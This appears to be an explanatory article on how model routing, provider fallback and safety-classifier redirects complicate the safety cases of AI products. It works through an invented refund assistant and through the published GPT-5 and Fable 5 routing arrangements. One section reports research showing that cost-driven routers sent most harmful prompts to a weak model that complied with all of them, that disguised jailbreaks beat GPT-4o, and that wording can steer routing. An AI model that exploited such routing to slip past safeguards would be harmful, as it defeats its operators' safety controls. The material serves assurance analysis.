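# Model routing and provider fallback: assuring AI products whose serving model changes from request to request

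## What a safety case covers and what a routed product can serve

Model routing is the practice of choosing which of several models will answer each request to an AI product. A component called the router chooses from the model pool, the set of models the product can use. In provider fallback, the product passes a request to a fallback model, or to the same model on another company's machines, when the first choice returns an error, exceeds its quota or becomes unavailable. Engineers call this switch failover. The user usually sees one product name and one chat window, regardless of the serving model (the model that produced the answer).

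Up to three organisations are involved in producing an answer. The developer trained the model, the host runs it on its servers, and the operator builds the product that customers use. One company can do all three, but an online shop with a support assistant is typically only an operator and rents its models from hosts that may or may not have developed them. The host is often called "the provider", hence the term "provider fallback".

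Operators accept a changing serving model mostly because it saves money. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing system for mixed fleets of models and reports that prices vary about tenfold per token, the word fragment by which hosts bill. A product that sends easy questions to a cheap model therefore pays much less than one that sends everything to the best model. The same model can also differ in price from host to host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports a 36-hour live run in which a router spread queries for one open-weight model (a model that anyone may download and serve) over 12 hosts. Serving costs fell by 63.7% against a fixed reference, or 57.1% after including the cost of the router's own test queries. The run shows that the method works with real hosts, but it cost less than eight cents in total, so it is weak evidence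 of what a large operator would pay.

Besides reducing cost, routing can make a product faster and more reliable, because smaller models tend to answer faster and a second host keeps the product running when the first one is down. The operator can also use routing as a control, by keeping confidential requests on its own machines or redirecting a request that looks risky to a model that handles such requests more cautiously. Liu and colleagues describe how a hospital, a cost-conscious developer tool and a company with several cloud suppliers could all run the same router under different rules. These are sensible engineering choices, but they are hard to reconcile with a safety case, the document in which an operator is supposed to show that its product is safe.

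### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that carmakers, healthcare and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks. The wider term "assurance case" also covers properties other than safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) cites the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which requires an auditable artefact with a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, the underlying evidence and the explicit assumptions.

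*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

The example is an invented product, the refund assistant, which handles customer service for an online shop and can issue refunds without asking staff. A very short safety case for it might run as follows.

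- **Claim:** fewer than one refund request in 1,000 ends in a refund that the shop's policy forbids.
- **Evidence:** testers sent the assistant 3,000 scripted refund requests, and none of them led to a forbidden refund.
- **Argument:** if the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a clean run of that length would be improbable.

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence *c* is 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*). Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for recording assurance evidence, calculates that at 95% confidence 2,995 clean trials bring the bound below 0.001. So 3,000 clean trials are just enough, provided that the scripted requests resemble what customers really write and that customers reach the same system the testers tested. The second condition is easy to overlook because it hardly needed stating for most of the history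 of safety cases.

### Why the assured system was supposed to stand still

In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers design to a precise specification, search for hazards with established techniques and expect the same inputs to produce the same outputs. Lee and colleagues note that once a system has been validated against fixed requirements, its safety justification stays largely settled until the next design change or certification cycle. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, similarly says that traditional assurance cases assume a relatively stable artefact, a relatively stable body of evidence and a change process that humans manage.

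Aviation law ties approval to a defined configuration. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's rule *21.A.31 Type design* makes the drawings and specifications that define the configuration part of the approved design. The American counterpart, *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations), classifies every change to an approved design as minor or major. For a major change, the applicant must supply data and show that the changed areas still comply. For engines, approval of a major change covers only the specific configuration on which the applicant made it, unless the applicant names other configurations of the same engine type and shows that the change is compatible with them.

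Traditional assurance permits several configurations, but somebody has to name each one and show that it is acceptable. For example, an engine is not approved merely because it looks like a related engine that already has approval.

AI products make it hard to supply such a list. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on proprietary language models maintained by third parties, who may update them when they see fit. They contrast this with aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification. The owner of an AI application cannot assume that the assured configuration will stay frozen. Because updates may come without notice, the risks can shift in ways that the owner can neither anticipate nor check, and old test results lose their validity. This argument rests on analysis, and does not measure how often updates do damage. Their review of 112 studies did find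 that at most a tenth connect safety claims to monitoring in operation, which is where an unannounced change would have to show up.

A safety case need not be frozen. Feakins and colleagues insist that it is a through-life document, which engineers maintain from early development to decommissioning, and they criticise AI safety researchers for treating it as a justification written at the moment of deployment. Good practice does require this maintenance, and a diligent operator would revise its case after every model update. But it can do so only if it learns of the change and has time to react before customers use the new system.

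*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case that shows what careful revision looks like and where it stops helping. Its fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The top-level claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The claim explicitly covers every configuration the company holds during those months, meaning each combination of model version, scaffold (the software around the model) and permissions. Any update to one of these triggers a new validation. Until the updated agent passes, it may propose code but not merge it into the product.

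The design is sound for configurations that follow one another. The team acknowledges that the case is unfinished, because the 1-in-10,000 target has no derivation yet and much of the evidence does not exist. A routed product, however, holds all its configurations at once and switches between them from request to request, so there is no pause in which RobotCorp's rule could take effect. Unless the operator has validated a configuration beforehand, a customer is the first to try it.

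Operators would have an easier time if each model came with its own safety case. Adler and Klaes propose this approach for machinery, where a manufacturer would compose its case from its suppliers' cases and check that the assumptions in one match the guarantees in another. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier model developers do not currently offer their customers such component cases. The closest example they had to work with was a Google DeepMind argument about covert misbehaviour by its models, which concerned deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. An operator with five models in its pool therefore has to find evidence about all five itself.

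### Configurations, and which of them a request can reach

Listing a product's configurations requires a definition of what counts as one. Published lists of what makes up a configuration vary in length, and RobotCorp's has three items. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes anything that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, such as model weights, system prompts, tools, misuse classifiers, safety filters, serving code and hardware. The list in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also includes caching, the reuse of stored results.

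For a routed product it is practical to write a configuration as a tuple of five parts:

*c* = (model version, host, precision and settings, prompt and tools, filters)

The model version is a particular set of trained weights. Precision is the number of bits the host uses for each number in the model, which hosts sometimes reduce to save memory, and the settings include how randomly the model picks its words. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and the tools are the actions the model can take, such as issuing a refund. Filters are mostly safety classifiers, which are separate models that inspect requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Together the five parts determine how the product answers one request. Some authors count the router as a sixth part, but the tuple here excludes it because the router selects among configurations and does not belong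 to any single one.

The nominal configuration, *c*₀, is the one that the safety case describes and on which the testers ran their tests. The reachable set, *R*, contains every configuration that the operator's rules, its suppliers' rules or a fault can put in front of a user. If *E* is the set of configurations for which the case holds evidence, the unassured remainder is what is left of *R* after taking away *E*:

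*U* = *R* \ *E*

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) offers a starting point for finding *R*. It concerns gateways, the software that sits between an application and several hosts and applies routing and failover rules. It defines a route as a combination of provider, model, account and network endpoint. A contract for each request lists the routes on which the request may start and the permitted steps from one route to another. Each step has its own list of failures, and the gateway may take the step only after one of them occurs. One can find all the routes the contract allows by beginning at the starting routes and following the steps until no new route turns up.

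Switching off fallback does not necessarily leave a product with one configuration, because an operator that deletes every fallback step still has all its starting routes. The number of routes is only a lower bound on the number of configurations, because a route does not specify the precision, the system prompt or the state of the filters, and any of these can change while the route stays the same.

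Coverage always applies to a particular claim. Srivastava also uses a refund agent as an example, with synthetic data, and claims that a check on the server rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes. Evidence for that claim can remain valid when the model changes, but evidence about the model's own judgement does not carry over without further argument. In the same example, a major model update invalidates the test record that depends critically on the model, and the claim based on that record goes back to "unresolved". The dependencies are illustrative, and nobody has yet validated the method in practice. The underlying principle is much less controversial: an operator can rely on a test result only for the setup that the testers examined, under the same conditions and for the time that the tests covered.

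*R* may even stop including *c*₀. If a host retires the tested version but keeps the name, the safety case describes a product that customers can no longer use. Ristea and Mavroudis would call the claims in such a case "unbound" because, although they may be true of the system that the testers evaluated, nobody can get back to that system by its name. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines, recommends that a top-level claim identify the system and model versions, the tools and the operating domain. An operator that follows this advice will at least notice when its product no longer matches its safety case.

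### Operator's rules, supplier's rules and faults

The reachable set has three sources, and an operator's knowledge of them differs a great deal.

The operator's own routing rules are easy to check, because they are all in a configuration file that a tester can read line by line. They specify which requests go to the small model, which topics lead to a redirect and what happens when the budget runs out.

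Suppliers' rules are harder to see. Ristea and Mavroudis list staged rollouts, experiments on a fraction of users, versions for particular jurisdictions and policy layers for particular accounts. A supplier can introduce any of these without changing the model name. Most of this is ordinary maintenance, and none of it requires bad faith. They cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept the same generic name throughout.

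They also tested how consistently a model name refers to one configuration. Between March and May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt, with fixed settings and from a single account, to six OpenAI model names. With each of the 69,600 responses, they recorded a field that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration behind the response. The most consistent of the six names, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different values, and the most frequent value accounted for only 18.8% of its responses. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the values mean, so a new value does not prove that customers would notice any difference, but the result is evidence against assuming that a dated name refers to one configuration.

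Faults can change the configuration that serves a request. In an outage, the operator has normally chosen in advance where requests will go, but not when the switch happens or how long it lasts. Other faults produce configurations that nobody chose, for instance when a safety classifier fails to respond in time and the product continues without it. A change can also have more than one source, as when a supplier hosting the model caps monthly usage and the operator decides what the product does on reaching the cap.

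### Counting the refund assistant's configurations

Suppose the shop's refund assistant uses a large model and a small model, both rented and each available from two hosts, A and B. The router sends complicated requests to the large model and simple ones to the small model, using host B whenever host A is busy. If neither host responds, the request goes to a failure fallback, which is a model from a different developer. If the shop has used up its monthly quota, the request goes to a quota fallback, which is an older and cheaper model. Two models on two hosts make four routes, and the two fallbacks bring the total to six.

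A safety classifier is meant to check every request before any money moves. If it does not respond in time, the assistant proceeds without it, because the shop has decided not to keep customers waiting. Each of the six routes can therefore run with or without the classifier, which makes twelve possible configurations for a single request. This count assumes that the prompt, tools and precision are fixed within each route.

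The shop's safety case, described above, includes 3,000 clean tests. The testers ran them on the large model on host A, with the filter on.

| Route | When a customer meets it | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, host A | Complicated request | Covered (nominal) | Unassured |
| Large model, host B | Complicated request, host A busy | Unassured | Unassured |
| Small model, host A | Simple request | Unassured | Unassured |
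| Small model, host B | Simple request, host A busy | Unassured | Unassured |
| Failure fallback | Neither host responds | Unassured | Unassured |
| Quota fallback | Monthly quota used up | Unassured | Unassured |

Eleven of the twelve configurations have no evidence behind them, though some are more worrying than others. The large model should behave much the same on host B as on host A, but that is an untested expectation about another company's servers. Running the large model without its filter is a bigger concern, because the filter may have contributed to the clean test run, and the tests did not measure how much. It is also quite possible that nobody at the shop has ever watched either of the two fallback models issue a refund.

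The number of gaps says nothing yet about how many customers fall into them. Let *w* be the share of refund requests that the nominal configuration handles. The tests limit its failure rate to 0.001, while for the remaining requests they set no limit at all, so the most that they establish for the product as a whole is

failure rate ≤ *w* × 0.001 + (1 − *w*) × 1

If the router gives 70% of refund requests to the small model, *w* is at most 0.3 and the bound is about 0.7, which is useless. Even if the product almost always runs in its nominal configuration, with *w* at 0.99, the bound is about 0.011, eleven times the rate in the claim.

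This is the worst case, in which the fallback model grants a forbidden refund every time. The safety case contains no evidence that the model would do better, even though nobody seriously expects it to do this badly. An average over the year can also mislead, because the failure fallback may handle almost no requests for months and then every request during an outage.

Twelve is also a minimum. If the developer tries out a new version of the large model on some of host A's traffic, the assistant has seven routes and fourteen configurations, and the shop may not know it. Adding a safety check that can fail independently of the classifier would double the original twelve to twenty-four. In general, *m* models on *h* hosts each, with *b* fallbacks and *k* components that may be on or off, give (*m* × *h* + *b*) × 2^*k* configurations per request. A conversation of several turns has even more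 possible paths, because the serving model may change between turns.

A narrower claim is much easier to support for the configurations in the same table. Suppose the shop's payment server refuses any refund above $200, whichever model sends the request. If every route must go through that server and the limit works, then "no refund exceeds $200" holds for all twelve configurations and for any that a supplier adds later. This does not show that smaller refunds comply with the shop's policy. That still depends on the serving model's judgement, which the shop has not tested in eleven of the twelve configurations.

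## Routing by difficulty, cost and usage limits

The refund assistant's router chooses between the large and the small model before either has responded, so it has to estimate how hard the request is. A usage limit moves the customer to a cheaper model when a counter reaches its maximum, regardless of what the next message contains. In their basic form, neither mechanism checks whether the cheaper model is safe for the request.

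### How a learned router picks a model

A learned router is a prediction program that its developers have trained on past requests. It typically works in five steps.

1. The request arrives, together with the conversation so far and details such as the customer's subscription.
2. The router converts the text into numbers. These can be simple features, such as the length of the message, or an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
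3. From these numbers it predicts how good an answer each model in the pool would give.
4. It compares the predicted gain from a better model with the extra price.
5. It dispatches the request to the chosen model, which becomes the serving model.

The router that Liu and colleagues describe uses both predictions and written rules to route requests. It can extract thirteen types of signal from a request. Simple signals, such as language and length, take less than a millisecond, while those that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds. The operator's rules combine the signals with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule has its own list of candidate models, and a selection algorithm picks one from that list.

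Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, express the aim of routing as a trade-off between quality and cost. The best routing function *R* is the one that maximises

λ*Q*(*R*) − *C*(*R*)

where *Q* is the quality of the responses, *C* is their cost, and λ sets how much the operator will pay for quality. For a single request *x*, this means picking the model *m* with the highest λ*q*ₘ(*x*) − *c*ₘ, its predicted quality times λ, minus its price. With one large and one small model, the rule reduces to a threshold. The router sends the request to the large model when

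*q*_large(*x*) − *q*_small(*x*) ≥ τ, where τ = (*c*_large − *c*_small) / λ

The threshold τ is therefore the price difference divided by the value of quality. RouteLLM, an open-source family of routers, uses a very similar rule. It predicts the probability that the stronger model's answer would beat the weaker model's, and picks the stronger model when that probability reaches the threshold.

When Kassem and colleagues raised τ from 0.6 to 0.8 on a standard set of test conversations, the share of mathematics questions that went to the stronger model fell from 100% to zero. Other categories, such as role-play, also shifted towards the weaker model. An operator who makes a small change to τ to save money can move a whole category of requests to a different model without changing any of the models. A safety case that relies on the stronger model handling the difficult requests should therefore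 record τ among its assumptions.

### What the router learns, and what its objective omits

RouteLLM trains its router on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. It adds 120,000 synthetic examples. Each example contains a question, the two models compared, and the result, which is a win for one model or a tie. The router learns from these examples which questions people think warrant the stronger model.

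Votes and prices give the router very little information about safety. If voters reward careful answers, the quality score will reflect some caution, but votes could just as easily favor unsafe answers, because a visitor who asks for something harmful may well prefer the model that supplies it. The formula λ*Q* − *C* has no term that distinguishes an unhelpful answer from a dangerous one.

To see the consequence, suppose that a customer asks the refund assistant for $40 back on an item outside the return period. The message is short and easy to understand. Suppose also that the shop values a perfect answer at 12 cents, so λ is 12, and that the two models charge 0.2 and 2 cents per request. (All the figures in the table are invented.)

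| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quality | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Price | 0.2 cents | 2 cents |
| Score without a safety term | 10.36 | 9.16 |
| Chance of a forbidden refund | 3% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss on $40 | 120 cents | 8 cents |
| Score with a safety term | −109.64 | 1.16 |

The threshold is 1.8 / 12 = 0.15 and the difference in predicted quality is only 0.05, so the router picks the small model. This is the correct decision for the objective it has. The choice reverses once the shop subtracts the expected loss:

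λ*q*ₘ(*x*) − *c*ₘ − μ*h*ₘ(*x*)

Here *h*ₘ(*x*) is the probability that model *m* causes the harm, and μ is the cost of that harm. Estimating *h* is hard because the shop would have to know how often each model grants forbidden refunds on requests of this kind, and its safety case lacks that evidence for the small model. A simpler remedy is a fixed rule that the large model handles every request that could move money. This saves less, but it requires only that the router recognise a refund request, which the shop can test directly.

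Liu and colleagues treat safety as a set of explicit signals alongside cost and difficulty, including detectors for personal data and for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The operator decides which rules use these signals, so a rule for customer support can enforce strict checks on personal data while a rule for coding questions leaves them out. The system computes only the signals that at least one active rule needs. This is efficient, but choosing a route can also change which checks apply. If the router misclassifies a support request as a coding question, the request would go to the wrong model and also skip the check on personal data.

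### Cascades

In a cascade, the small model always goes first. A scorer, which may be another model, examines its answer *a* and accepts it if

*s*(*x*, *a*) ≥ τ

Otherwise the request escalates to the large model. Liu and colleagues mention this arrangement for their cost-conscious developer tool. Whereas a router predicts the quality of an answer that does not exist yet, a cascade judges a real one, which ought to be easier. The price is that some requests pay for two answers. If a share *p* of requests needs the large model, the average costs, leaving out the router and the scorer, are

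router: (1 − *p*) × *c*_small + *p* × *c*_large

cascade: *c*_small + *p* × *c*_large

At the shop's invented prices and with *p* = 0.3, the router costs 0.74 cents per request and the cascade costs 0.80, compared with 2 cents for using only the large model. If more than 90% of requests escalate, the cascade costs more than using only the large model. Customers whose requests escalate also wait for the small model and then the large one.

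A cascade can improve safety because a scorer checks the small model's answer before the customer sees it. How much this helps depends on what the scorer has learned to detect. A scorer trained on quality could accept a fluent, complete answer that breaks the shop's policy, or reject a correct refusal as unhelpful and escalate the request to a larger model. The shop also has to hold back every tool action until the scorer accepts the answer. Otherwise, a small model that can issue refunds could send the money before its answer is checked.

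A cascade also changes which requests each model receives. The large model gets only those the small model handled badly, which are likely to be harder than the average request in a test set. A router has a similar effect. In both cases, a failure rate measured on all requests may be wrong for the requests a particular model receives.

### Harmful prompts and the weaker model

Kassem and colleagues tested what cost-driven routers do with harmful requests. They built a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized") from nine sets of prompts covering coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, privacy and safety. They made many of the prompts easy to test whether routers respond to difficulty or only to subject matter. The safety set contained 50 harmful requests from the existing AdvBench collection.

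The study covered three open routers from the RouteLLM family and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several developers. The open routers chose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small open-weight model (Mistral 7B in the safety tests). Each commercial router chose between a stronger and a weaker model from the same developer.

| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model | Easy coding problems sent to the stronger model |
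|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 4% | 99.8% |
| BERT classifier (open) | 8% | 100% |
| Language-model classifier (open) | 48% | 100% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 7% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | 24% |

Four of the five routers sent most harmful prompts to the weaker model, although the language-model classifier's split was close to even. The Bedrock router for Meta's models sent most of them to the stronger model. The open routers also sent nearly every easy coding problem to the expensive model, which suggests that they had learned to recognise topics rather than estimate difficulty.

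In the safety tests, Mistral 7B complied with every harmful request, whether or not Kassem and colleagues disguised it. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests and all those with a moderately strong disguise, but complied with 60% of those with the most persuasive disguise. A router that sends 96% of the plain requests to Mistral and 4% to GPT-4o therefore lets about 96% of them succeed. Choosing between the two models at random would let about half succeed.

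These numbers depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which had almost no resistance to misuse. The paper gives no comparable success rates for the models behind the commercial routers, so the 10% figure for Anthropic's models shows where the prompts went, not whether more of them succeeded. The cause is also unclear. The paper links the routing of harmful prompts to similar examples in the training data, and suggests that an attacker could exploit this by planting examples. But it later describes the same kind of data as mostly favouring the stronger model, which would push the prompts the other way. A simpler explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that many harmful requests look easy because they are short and plainly worded.

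Kassem and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and operators have since replaced most of them. The percentages are therefore out of date, but they still show that a router can save money as intended while concentrating harmful requests on the model least able to refuse them. An operator can check its own router for this with little compute, because the check requires only the routing decisions, not the models' answers. Requesters also have some influence over routing, because the wording of a request can affect which model receives it.

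### GPT-5 and its system card

The best-known product built on a learned router was ChatGPT after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published at launch, describes GPT-5 as a system of several models. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, while a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, reasoned at length before answering harder ones. A router chose between them in real time based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as typing "think hard about this".

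OpenAI continuously retrained the router on usage data, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. Subscribers to higher tiers could also use gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which gpt-5-thinking does more computation in parallel before answering. ChatGPT could therefore answer with any of five models or settings, depending on the question, the user's subscription and how much the user had already asked that day or week.

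Usage limits complicate testing because they depend on the account's history. A tester who opens a new account and sends a few dozen prompts may never get a response from a mini model, while a heavy user may get them every day. To cover the mini model, the tester has to use up the quota deliberately or test the model directly.

OpenAI tested the models separately. In its jailbreak tests, it inserted known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content and used an automated grader to measure the share of responses that were not unsafe. It found each model roughly on a par with its predecessor. For a routed product, the difference between the two current models matters more.

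| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity and non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.934 | 13 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.948 | 52 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.978 | 22 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.967 | 6.6 |

For illicit requests, the failure rates are 1 − 0.995 = 0.005 and 1 − 0.934 = 0.066, so the fast model failed about 13 times as often. Because the scores are published to only three decimal places, the ratios are imprecise when failures are very rare. The ratio could be between 12 and 15 for illicit requests and between 34 and 105 for violence. The fast model still did much worse in all four categories.

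The failure rate of the whole product depends on the router. If a share *s* of jailbreak attempts reaches gpt-5-main, and the attempts it receives resemble the test set, the rate for illicit requests is

*s* × 0.066 + (1 − *s*) × 0.005

This gives 3.6% when *s* is 0.5 and 6.0% when *s* is 0.9. OpenAI did not publish *s*, and continuous retraining could change it from week to week even if both models stayed exactly as tested. However, if both models faced the same prompts, no router choosing between them could have produced a failure rate above 7.1% on those prompts, the sum of the two rates, because an attempt succeeds only if it succeeds against the model that receives it. This limit leaves out the mini models, each of which would add its own failures to the sum.

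Most of the safety work was on gpt-5-thinking, which answered fewer questions than gpt-5-main. OpenAI reports that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours red teaming gpt-5-thinking (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). Two research organisations also evaluated it, METR for dangerous autonomy and Apollo Research for deception. This focus makes sense if the most capable model poses the most serious risks. For everyday failures, such as giving in to a known jailbreak, gpt-5-main deserved at least as much attention.

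OpenAI mentions testing the system "end-to-end directly in the final product", and two outside groups reported 47 findings after spending two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connections to other services. But the card contains no results for the router itself. It does not report which models the router sent harmful requests to, or how often the system failed when the router, rather than the tester, chose the model.

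### Results carried over from one model to another

In several places OpenAI relied on results from a similar configuration. For example, it did not repeat its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, because it judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies". This assumption is reasonable, since the underlying model is the same and only the amount of computation differs. But OpenAI did not rely on it for biological capabilities. It tested the pro setting separately there, because extra computation can raise performance and the model was already close to a danger threshold. Extra computation could also change how the model responds to a jailbreak, though not necessarily for the worse.

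The danger threshold was the "High" level for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. They include two monitors: a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model that then judges whether the content is safe to show.

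According to OpenAI, these monitors covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. The list does not include gpt-5-main or gpt-5-main-mini, probably because OpenAI did not consider the fast models capable enough to need the monitors. If so, the router's choice of model determined whether a biology question passed through the monitors, and safety depended on the fast models actually being too weak to help. OpenAI reused the monitors from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not test them again with GPT-5. In the ChatGPT agent tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set.

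A mini model is not always less capable or less careful than its larger sibling. On two sets of adversarial biology prompts, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave safe responses slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking (93.6% against 92.1%, and 96.8% against 95.7%). In simulated attacks on computer networks, it solved one scenario without help in two of 30 attempts, whereas gpt-5-thinking solved none, although OpenAI judged that neither model posed a high cyber risk. An operator therefore cannot tell from the size or price of a usage-limit fallback whether it is safe, and has to test it to find out.

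### The router's launch, withdrawal and replacement

The router caused trouble immediately. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that users complained about worse performance and a loss of control, and that OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for some subscribers and said it had fixed "buggy routing". Goldman does not explain what the bug was or how many requests it affected. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other, but he could not confirm it. Routing faults are hard to detect from tests of individual models, because the results remain accurate even when users get the wrong model.

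Novyny.live's *ChatGPT 5 gets major upgrade with 3 new response modes* reports that OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and that the mini version took over after 3,000 Thinking messages in a week.

Four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a note of 11 December 2025 in which OpenAI said it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for these users. After the change, they got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they asked for reasoning themselves.

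OpenAI apparently withdrew the router for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on a report in *Wired*, cites an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. It had also raised costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said shortly after the launch that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the next tier up. OpenAI itself said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The withdrawal also meant that messages showing signs of distress were no longer forwarded to more suitable models. OpenAI justified this by pointing to GPT-5.2 Instant's better safety scores.

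Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI, they could turn it on or off in the settings. OpenAI retired it for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, although ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". By the end of October, paying users chose a model and a level of thinking from a menu. GPT-6 Sol answered at every level from Instant to Extra High, and the larger GPT-6 Astra answered at the Pro level.

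ChatGPT still changes models automatically in several cases, mostly at usage limits. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that after a user reaches a limit on thinking, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", but doesn't name the model. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are switched automatically to GPT-5.6 at a medium level of thinking, which is an older model and uses less computation. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically when they have selected Instant.

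Fallback models can be hard to notice. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model that users reached after exhausting their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant. The replacement, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, did not appear in the menu because it served only as a fallback. OpenAI's announcement listed better tone, stronger personalisation and fewer factual errors, but included no safety results. In other cases OpenAI has removed the need for a fallback. It gave free and Go users unlimited text chats in August, subject to safeguards against abuse, and in September it stopped moving Plus and Pro users to a smaller voice model when they reached their limit.

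Even with less automatic routing, outsiders cannot always tell which model answers. According to the release notes of 7 October, free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, with their rollout starting the next day. At the end of the month, the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them. A gradual rollout or an outdated page could explain the difference, but an outside tester could not tell from these two pages which model to test for the free version of ChatGPT.

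## Redirecting risky requests to another model

A redirect changes the model for safety reasons, unlike a cost-driven router or a usage limit. When a safety classifier flags a request as risky, the product answers with a different model, either because that model lacks the knowledge to do much harm or because it handles such requests more carefully. The user usually gets an answer instead of a refusal, but the safety case then depends on the classifier, the second model and the rule that connects them.

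### The path of a redirected request

The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, suspended it the same month, restored it, and followed it with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The two configurations differ in their safety filters, so Anthropic's case for offering Fable 5 to the public depends largely on its classifiers and on what happens after they trigger.

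According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers in the company's own apps check every request to Fable 5 for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, biology that could be used for harm as well as good, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model (distillation), and the development of frontier language models. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and content from connected services. So if a student uploads a paper on toxins and asks for a summary, the paper's text can cause a block.

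If a classifier triggers, Claude reruns the blocked request in the same conversation on a model from the less capable Opus series. The student sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the student selects Fable again. Switching back may trigger another redirect, because the original request remains in the conversation.

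Opus has its own safety systems and may block the request too. Opus 5 can also fall back to another model, so a request may be redirected more than once. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the request is paused instead of redirected, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model.

The same mechanism could affect the refund assistant, even though its work has nothing to do with biology. If the shop sells pesticides and the assistant reads a customer's order history, a product description could trigger the biology classifier during a plain refund request, and a second model would then handle the refund.

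### Share of sessions and choice of fallback

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, calling the figure "early data". This is a share of sessions, not of requests or users. A biologist would have seen redirects often, because Fable 5 initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, while someone writing advertising copy might never have seen one.

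The figure also does not measure how well the classifiers work. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, include dangerous requests that the classifiers rightly stopped and harmless ones they stopped by mistake. Any dangerous request they missed counts towards the 95%.

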